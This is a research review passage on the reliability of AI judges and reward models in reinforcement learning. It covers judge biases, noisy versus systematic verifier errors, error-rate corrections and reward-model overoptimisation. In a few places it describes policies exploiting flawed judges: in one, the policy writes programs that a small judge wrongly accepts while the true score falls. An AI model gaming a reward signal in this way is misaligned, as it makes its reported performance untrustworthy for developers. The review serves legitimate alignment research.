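Judges also differ in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), reversing the order in a set of deliberately misleading pairs changed 32% of verdicts for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for four releases of MiniMax M2. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 has a strong bias toward the second answer and that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has almost no bias toward either position.

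The way researchers read a judge's verdict can exaggerate how often it flips. To save time, some read it from the first token the judge would produce, although judges don't always start with a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge started with something else. The verdict appeared to flip on 89.7% of these pairs when read from the first token, but on 47.5% when read from the judge's finished answer.

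Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes a pure position bias but doubles the number of judgments. It also turns every pair whose verdict flips with the order into a tie, which gives training no information about which answer is better. Position bias doesn't arise when a judge scores each answer separately.

### Length, tone and citations

In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner, although winners were on average only 13 to 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers reduced this gap to about one word, the longer summary won 57%. The 74% figure may overstate the bias toward length, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

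A cleaner test of length bias adds filler to an answer and checks whether the verdict changes. By this measure, Yang and colleagues found a length bias of 55% in Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% in the MiniMax models. The preference for longer answers may have reversed in the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised padding, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rewarded it.

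Newer judges are no better at ignoring tone. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer. The 2026 judges picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time. When an answer contained padding or an emotional tone, like anger or cheerfulness, the rate fell to between 77% and 84%. The judges also tended to reject a better answer if it cited an invented source.

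Some of these changes may not be mistakes. An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, and a judge may have good reason to distrust a citation that looks fake. Lukassen and colleagues didn't have people judge the altered answers, so they couldn't separate reasonable reactions from bias.

They also tested eight *typed decision models*, a new kind of AI judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. These cost far less than ordinary AI judges, but all eight showed position bias. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. If a developer used the probability as the reward, even changes in it too small to reverse a verdict could affect training.

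### Do judges favour their own models?

A judge may favour its own answers, or those of models from the same developer. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often deserve to win. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how the obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family of models with its support for other families, can fail. By that measure, a Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and a Yi judge had none, mostly because Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the test and Yi the weakest.

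A better method compares different judges on the same answers. Awuni and colleagues did this with older open models from four families, including Qwen and Yi. They found that each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same principle with eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, and it persisted without a rubric. The gap was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

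Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. In Awuni and colleagues' data, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token for that judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A model may also repeat its own errors when it grades. If it treats a false claim as true when it answers a question, it will probably do the same when it grades the answer.

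Judges' bias towards their own model family varies in size between studies. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found that judges were only modestly more lenient towards their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of the three models whose answers it examined.

If a judge gave the same bonus to every answer from the policy's model family, the bonus would cancel out in GRPO, where every answer in a group comes from the policy. It would matter more when a judge compares answers from different models to create preference data. A bonus that varies with how predictable each answer is could also affect GRPO.

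### Leniency and long lists of rules

AI judges can differ in how leniently they grade the same answers. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave three judges a set of answers and a checklist for each. GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the requirements as met, while GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges checked one criterion at a time and explained their reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

Gupta and Joshi's survey also compares a weak rubric judge with a panel of stronger models. The weak judge had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical criteria, and 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science criteria. A judge that already accepts most good answers can become more lenient only by accepting more bad ones, which makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

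A long list of rules can make a judge more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a Princeton study by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), tested six judges on 500 conversations between people and AI models. The judges checked each conversation for violations of 57 rules, first all together and then one at a time. The rules were simplified from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the whole set, the two methods should agree.

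AI judges can miss a violation when they check many rules at once. In one conversation, a model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it checked all 57 rules. Liao and colleagues describe a similar case on their project's website. When GPT-OSS-120B checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it objected to an answer that urged a slightly drunk user to take over driving from a drunker friend. It approved the same answer when it had the full list.

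The methods disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and on 40% to 80% with all 57. Where verdicts on a rule shifted, the judge was almost always more lenient when it was given the full list. The disagreement came from these changed verdicts on individual rules, not from a failure to combine them. When the judges had to write a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others.

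False alarms in the separate checks could explain some of the disagreement. If each check had an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of harmless conversations. Liao and colleagues had no known correct verdicts to compare the methods against, so their results don't show which method was right more often.

*RubricEval* gives some evidence that judges are more accurate when they check criteria separately. Measured against its reference labels, GPT-4.1 with reasoning was 82% accurate when it checked one criterion at a time and 70% accurate when it checked the whole list at once. The comparison may be biased towards separate checks, because the models that helped create the labels also judged disputed criteria one at a time.

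Liao and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the inconsistency:

- **Prompting:** Requiring a verdict on every rule helped three of the six judges but made two worse.
- **Training:** They trained Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones. On new conversations, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.
- **Clearer rules:** They had a model revise the rules to add explicit priorities and exemptions. The two best versions resolved the disagreement in 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations and introduced it in 4.0%.

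They did not test whether a more consistent judge trains a better policy.

### Hard questions and disputed criteria

Without a reference answer, checking a solution can require much of the knowledge needed to produce one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on this problem with 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to difficult questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. GPT-4o answered each question several times, getting it right on some attempts and wrong on others. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, judges couldn't rely on differences in style between models.

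GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance as a judge of these pairs. The test was probably harder for GPT-4o than for other models of similar ability, because it used questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer models can solve much harder problems. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on the same benchmark. They picked the correct answer in 60% to 69% of pairs where reversing the order of the answers didn't change their verdict, and in 47% to 51% of pairs where it did. A changed verdict was therefore a useful sign that the judgment was unreliable.

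Judges of single answers also make more mistakes on harder problems. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Even with a reference, general language models were about 20 points less accurate on the hard items in VerifyBench, a test of verifiers.

Rubrics break a difficult judgment into smaller ones, but some of these remain hard. To build *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues had four AI judges check whether answers met individual criteria. They discarded the criteria on which all four initially agreed and had the judges reconsider the rest one at a time. The criteria on which the judges then agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments about the criteria still in dispute. The criteria on which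 both models agreed became the hard set of 1,452 items.

The scores below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the answer met and its accuracy on criteria the answer did not meet. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on the hard set | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% | 0.66 |
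| o3 | 84.8% | 0.70 |

GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set, 28 points higher than on the set where the criteria were in dispute. The high score for o3 is less informative because o3 helped decide the labels. The labels matched human verdicts on 85.0% of a 160-item sample from both sets, so small differences between the best judges may not mean much.

The scores come from deliberately difficult cases, so they don't measure how often judges err on a typical rubric. Judges had particular trouble deciding whether an answer stayed on topic, completed its task or maintained an assigned role. These criteria often lack a clear boundary between success and failure. Judges also struggled with format requirements, which may be clear enough for a program to check instead.

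## Do random mistakes cap the final model or only slow its training?

Random mistakes mostly slow training, provided the judge still favours good answers over bad ones. They also lower the final result if training stops before the policy has caught up, or if a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Experiments that deliberately reversed some of the judge's verdicts reduced performance by anywhere from almost nothing to 30 percentage points.

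### Flipped labels in comparisons

Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and a faulty form then reverses each label with probability ε. The share of labels that favour A is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, this comes to 0.68. A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many here. With enough labels, a reward model can learn the right order for any ε below 0.5.

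The scores do change, however, and under the Bradley-Terry model A's lead falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. Flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At the same ε, the gap shrinks by 40% if 55% of raters prefer A, and by 71% if 99% do. Direct comparisons can never put B more than 1.39 points below A, however bad B is, because at least a fifth of the labels will favour B.

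When the policy is trained with a KL penalty, these compressed reward gaps also weaken its preference for A over B. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often and the penalty's weight β is 0.5, the optimal policy gives A 94% of the time with clean labels and 82% when some are flipped. Lowering β to 0.27 would restore the 94%. But no single β corrects every pair, because the flips compress some gaps more than others.

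These figures assume unlimited labels. With a limited number, the reward model also learns some of the flipped labels, and then gives the same answer the same wrong score every time. Random errors in the labels can therefore cause systematic errors in the reward.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets. They trained reward models on each dataset, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and language model kept at least 90%.

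The worst result is more serious than it looks, because guessing is already right 50% of the time. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of that accuracy is right 55% of the time, so it has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 79% figure came from HH-RLHF, which Shen and colleagues suspect was noisier to begin with. Existing mistakes make added ones more harmful. If 16% of labels are already wrong at random, reversing a random 30% of all the labels has the same effect as reversing 36% of a clean dataset.

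Flipping labels made the reward models less confident, as the formula predicts. The probabilities they gave to the preferred answers moved towards 0.5 but usually did not cross it, so most rankings did not change.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where raters mark on a seven-level scale which answer is better and by how much. They replaced different shares of the labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three-quarters and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them replaced.

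Replacing a label with a random one is milder than reversing it, because a random label reverses the preference only three times in seven. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label one level up or down at random, and accuracy was 84.6%. Such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so this result applies only to mistakes about the strength of a preference.

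Neither study trained a policy, but Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) did in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained policies on open-ended questions from HelpSteer3, using reward models of different accuracy, and GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75% accurate model by only 4 points in net win rate, but it clearly beat the one trained with a 65% accurate model.

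This suggests that preference training tolerates some inaccuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of random mistakes. The reward models differed in how much training they had, and an undertrained model's errors are unlikely to be random. The controlled evidence on how random mistakes affect policies comes from verifiers of mathematics and code.

### Why GRPO can learn from a noisy verifier

Good answers score J higher than bad ones on average. GRPO divides this difference by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, so the average advantage of good answers is J/σ higher than that of bad ones.

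Rad and colleagues use this gap to calculate how fast the policy improves. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, the rate of change is

ds/dt = η × (J/σ) × s²(1 − s)²

where s is the share of the policy's answers that are good and η is the learning rate. The other factors are all positive while the policy still gives both kinds of answer, so the sign of J sets the direction of training:

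- If J is above 0, the share of good answers rises towards 100%.
- If J is 0, the share drifts without systematic improvement.
- If J is below 0, the share falls towards zero.

Without a KL penalty, a judge with a J of 0.2 therefore leads to the same final policy as a perfect one, given enough time. This holds only if J stays positive throughout training and the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start (s > 0), since training can't reinforce correct answers that the policy never gives.

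The slowdown grows as the policy improves. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. Training then runs at 73% of the speed it would with a perfect judge when 20% of the answers are good, 50% when 95% are good, and 26% when 99% are good. When nearly every answer is good, a perfect judge's scores barely vary, so σ is small and GRPO penalises each remaining bad answer heavily. Random rejections of good answers keep σ large and weaken that penalty.

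Rad and colleagues show that late in training, the share of bad answers falls as 1/t², where t is training time, if the judge never rejects a good answer, and as 1/t if it sometimes does. Halving that share then takes 41% more total training time in the first case and 100% more in the second. A judge's random mistakes may go almost unnoticed early in training but make the last few points very slow to gain.

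### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. They flipped the verdicts of a test suite at chosen rates, independently for each answer, and ran each setting five times. They then tested the policy on 594 new problems, grading its answers without added errors.

| Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J | Solved on first attempt |
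|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, because it ended after 1,410 steps, when the gains from training with different judges were still far apart. By then, training had gained 5.8 points with a judge whose J was 0.7 and 8.0 points with a perfect judge.

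The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a judge so close to uninformative. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may write longer answers. The training software gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds the length limit, even one that was heading toward a correct result, so longer answers would lower J further.

The J/σ formula suggests one reason why the two judges with a J of 0.3 gave different results. At the starting accuracy, the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect answers is about 1.6 for the judge that only rejects wrongly and 0.7 for the one that only accepts wrongly. The difference between the judges is smaller in groups of eight, because the judge that only rejects wrongly often rejects all eight answers, and the policy then learns nothing. The formula also predicts the reverse order once more than half of the answers are correct, so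 the result doesn't show that wrong rejections are always less harmful than wrong acceptances.

### How a KL penalty turns delay into loss

Under a KL penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the starting policy. Random mistakes weaken the push, so training settles closer to the starting policy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final accuracy is then strictly lower than with clean rewards, but still above the starting accuracy if J is positive.

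The effect is easiest to calculate for training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Good answers score J higher than bad ones on average, so the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of a good answer by exp(J/β). Suppose the policy starts at 20% correct, which is odds of 1 to 4, and β is 0.2. A perfect judge has a J of 1, so the odds are multiplied by 148 and the policy ends at 97% correct. A judge that mislabels 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones has a J of 0.8, so the odds are multiplied by 55 and the policy ends at 93%. Training with the noisy judge leaves more than twice as many wrong answers, and further training won't remove them.

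Since only the ratio J/β matters here, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.16 would bring the noisy judge's policy back to 97%. In this simplified setting, random mistakes have the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, so a developer can offset them by weakening the penalty. But a weaker penalty also leaves the policy freer to exploit any mistakes that aren't random.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies the reward, so the same penalty has less effect. By the formula El Mansouri and colleagues derive, training with either judge in the example would produce more than 99.9% correct answers at β = 0.2. At β = 1, the perfect judge would produce 68% and the noisy one 55%.

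### Why experiments disagree about the cost

The best-known evidence that training tolerates random mistakes comes from Lv and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. For some questions, they flipped the verdict on every answer. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

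*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports similar tolerance for Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed, and the researchers flipped the results for whole groups of 16 programs. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the clean runs at flip rates up to 20%, and 2.0 points lower at 30%. At 40%, the best score fell by 8.3 points. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and at a flip rate of 20% the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

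By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri's team, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data.

| Study | Verdicts flipped | KL penalty | Cost compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Whole question | No | 3.8 points at 40% flips |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Whole group | No | 2.0 points at 30% flips |
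| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Each program separately | No | 3.6 points at 10% flips |
| Rad and colleagues | Each answer separately | No | 2.2 points at J = 0.7 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Each answer separately | Yes | 0.2 to 30.7 points |

#### Flipping groups or single answers

Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability ε, the average update is 1 − 2ε times the update without flips and points in the same direction. Separate flips within a group also change the order of its answers.

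The difference is clearest when every answer in a group is correct. A perfect judge gives them equal scores, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. Flipping every verdict leaves the scores equal. But if each verdict flips separately with a 10% chance, a group of eight correct answers contains at least one rejection 57% of the time. If exactly one answer is rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65, a strong penalty for a correct answer. These penalties fall at random and cancel out over many groups, but they make individual updates less reliable.

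In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping 10% of whole groups lowered Qwen3-8B's best score by 0.9 points. Flipping 10% of programs separately lowered it by 3.6, and flipping 10% of individual test results lowered it by 4.6. The last two figures are each based on two runs.

Lv and colleagues argue instead that separate flips barely matter because they only make correct rewards rarer. The choice of algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. PPO doesn't divide by the spread of scores within a group, so it doesn't magnify a lone rejection in the same way.

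#### How much the model already knows

Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gained less than Qwen even from clean rewards, and that it tolerated flipped rewards poorly. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also finds large differences between models and subjects. With up to 30% of labels corrupted, most results stayed close to those with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted, while Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph problems got worse once 50% were corrupted. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers.

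In the training that succeeded with 70% corruption, the corrupted labels were probably wrong entries in the answer key rather than reversed verdicts. Reversing 70% of verdicts would make J −0.4, and learning would then contradict the theory. A wrong entry rejects the correct answer but rewards only one particular wrong answer, which the policy may seldom give, so it removes more signal than it reverses.

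Strong models may also need little help from the judge. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for 40 phrases typical of reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking any answers. Its score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, before its answers grew so long that many were cut off. Checking the answers raised the peak by only about 6 points, and flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions removed nearly 4 points, most of that gain.

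*Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise finds that noisy rewards work only when the model already suits the task. Rewards unrelated to correctness did not meaningfully improve Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, or either model tested on hard logic problems.

Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance may come from earlier exposure to the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model already trained on the problems may need little further training to produce the answers.

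#### Budget and training settings

A delay doesn't lower final performance if training continues until progress stops. In Lv's runs, accuracy levelled off within 150 steps, so the noisy runs had time to catch up. Rad's runs stopped earlier in training, and El Mansouri's used a fixed budget and a KL penalty. El Mansouri's team also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points. Unstable updates may therefore account for part of the large losses.

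Success on the first attempt can also fall while the model can still solve the same problems. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping 40% of groups reduced the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 81% to 76%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89%. This is what a delay would look like, since the model can still find the solutions but training has not yet made it find them reliably. These figures come from two runs per setting.

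### Real judges in place of random flips

The same study replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With the real tests, the policy's true score peaked at 90.0% and ended at 88.4%. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 87.1% and ended at 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, even as the scores the judge gave it rose.

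Random mistakes with a positive J shouldn't cause such a fall. A language model's mistakes depend on the program it reads, so the policy may have learned to write programs that this judge wrongly accepted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* doesn't establish how the fall happened, and it reports only one run per judge. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results they saw, but the smaller one's approvals were more often wrong. Its precision may have fallen partly because the policy it trained wrote worse programs, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the judges.

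### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the judge errs can adjust the verdicts so that they are right on average. If r is the verdict, 1 or 0, and b is the false positive rate, the corrected reward is

(r − b) / J

If a judge accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, the correction changes the reward for an acceptance from 1 to 1.14 and the reward for a rejection from 0 to −0.29. Good answers then average 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge. The correction can't make any single verdict more reliable, and it magnifies random variation in the rewards as J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, approaches zero.

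GRPO would undo this adjustment, because its normalisation removes any constant shift or scaling of the scores. Gupta and Joshi explain that developers must therefore correct the advantages after normalisation. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, dividing by J strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as lowering β does.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data and corrected for them. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code, compared with using the same reward models uncorrected. In a test with simulated flips, the small model Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected rewards than with clean ones. El Mansouri's team suggests that a regularising effect may explain this extra gain, which can't come from restoring the clean signal.

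Cai and colleagues (2025) developed a second correction that needs only the false negative rate. As Gupta and Joshi describe it, a small verifier rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, to keep a running estimate of that rate. In a simulation where the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, Cai's corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

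A similar correction makes DPO robust to random label flips. Let ℓ be the loss for a pair as labelled and ℓ′ the loss with the winner and loser swapped. The corrected loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, it is 1.33ℓ − 0.33ℓ′, where ℓ is the loss on the given label and ℓ′ is the loss on the opposite label.

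The formula treats every pair as equally likely to be mislabeled, which is doubtful for human preferences. If raters' true preferences split 60 to 40 between a brief and a detailed answer, a developer who assumes that 20% of labels are flipped will train the model as if the split were 67 to 33.

The corrections for verifiers have a similar weakness because they assume that all mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai's second correction failed when the answer key contained the policy's own common mistakes, even with the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

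## Why do systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones?

Random mistakes tend to average out over a long training run, but a systematic one can reward the same wrong answer every time. Training then treats that answer as right, and the policy may learn to give it more often. The harm depends on which answers the judge gets wrong and how easily the policy can produce them.

### A cap that more sampling can't lift

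Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones. If a developer keeps only the accepted answers, 18/26, or 69%, of them are correct. Sampling a million answers would produce a larger collection, but still only about 69% of it would be correct.

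Training hard on the same judge leads to the same figure, 69%. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of every accepted answer by exp(1/β), so training changes the total probability of the accepted answers but not their proportions relative to one another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) therefore describe this optimum as a filter in *Wrong the Same Way*. The policy is right 35% of the time at β = 1, 51% at β = 0.5 and 68% at β = 0.2, and tends to 69% as β approaches zero.

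The cap is easiest to calculate in odds:

odds of a right answer after filtering = starting odds × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the starting odds of a correct answer are 1 to 4, and the judge multiplies them by 9. If a policy starts at 2% correct, its odds are 1 to 49, and the same judge can raise them only to 9 to 49, a cap of 16%. The formula applies to each question separately. If half the questions start at 2% and half at 38%, the average is still 20%, but the average cap drops from 69% to 50%.

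Accepting wrong answers matters far more than rejecting right ones, because the cap depends on the ratio between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Raising the cap from 69% to 95% would require the judge to accept only 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 10%. A stricter judge that accepts 45% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones has a Youden's J of only 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the original judge, but its cap is 92%.

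Some real checkers accept far more than 10% of wrong answers. According to *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the public tests for programming problems accepted 9% to 18% of wrong answers, and constraint checks on logic puzzles accepted 44% to 65%. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems accepted 87% to 91% of the wrong ones. Even if that model accepted every right answer, filtering with it would raise a policy's share of correct answers from 20% to only about 22%.

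### Why the same error rates can be harmless

Now suppose the judge's mistakes are independent on each call, at the same rates. Filtering once still gives a collection that is 69% correct, but the developer can submit the accepted answers again. Each pass multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 9, so the collection is 95% correct after two passes and 99.5% after three. If the mistakes are fixed, the second pass gives the same verdicts as the first.

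Training averages out random mistakes in a similar way when they are redrawn for each judgment, because the policy gives the same or similar answers many times. With fixed mistakes, some wrong answers earn a reward of 1 every time, as much as any right answer. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy is therefore right only 68% of the time, compared with the 93% calculated earlier for random mistakes at the same rates. As β approaches zero, accuracy approaches 69% with fixed mistakes and 100% with random ones.

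Many judges fall between these two cases. An AI judge that writes out its reasoning may reach a different verdict when asked again, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated calls on the same answer are not independent. If the judge accepts a certain wrong answer 80% of the time, more calls will only confirm the mistake. A reward model normally repeats all its mistakes each time it scores the same answer, including those it learned from random slips by raters.

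The cap can be hard to notice when there are few samples. If a developer samples four answers and picks one at random from those the fixed judge accepts, the submission is right 48% of the time. It would be right 55% of the time if the judge never accepted a wrong answer. With 16 samples, the figures are 69% and 96%.

### Picking the best of many answers

Many judges return a score instead of a verdict, and developers can use that score to choose among sampled answers in two ways. In *rejection sampling*, they draw answers until one scores above a threshold. In *best-of-n*, they draw n answers and take the one with the highest score. Neither method trains the policy, so the judge's mistakes affect only which answer is selected.

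Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that the shape of the judge's ROC curve determines the accuracy of both methods on each question. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted at every possible threshold. Rejection sampling does better for a given amount of computation, but both methods converge to the same accuracy as computation grows without limit. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems agreed with the theory. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the accuracy that both methods converge to depends on the part of the curve near zero false positives, which covers only the highest-scoring answers.

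Suppose two judges both accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones at a lenient threshold. At a strict threshold, both accept 30% of right answers, but the first accepts 1% of wrong ones and the second accepts 6%. If a policy starts at 20% correct, tightening the threshold raises the cap on its accuracy from 69% to 88% with the first judge and lowers it to 56% with the second. The second judge gives some of its highest scores to wrong answers, and heavy sampling finds them. Dorner and colleagues prove that one generally can't predict results at high compute from results at low compute.

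### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In the first example, optimisation against a flawed judge levels off. An earlier OpenAI experiment showed that it can also make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised against each small model, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

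The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's own score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the change in gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, so this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains at first and β how quickly the gains wear off.

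The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the distance d is its square root. Taking the best of 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4, and taking the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. The best-of-n score curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

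Larger reward models did better mainly because β was smaller. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size. In best-of-n, halving β without changing α doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any distance, although the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

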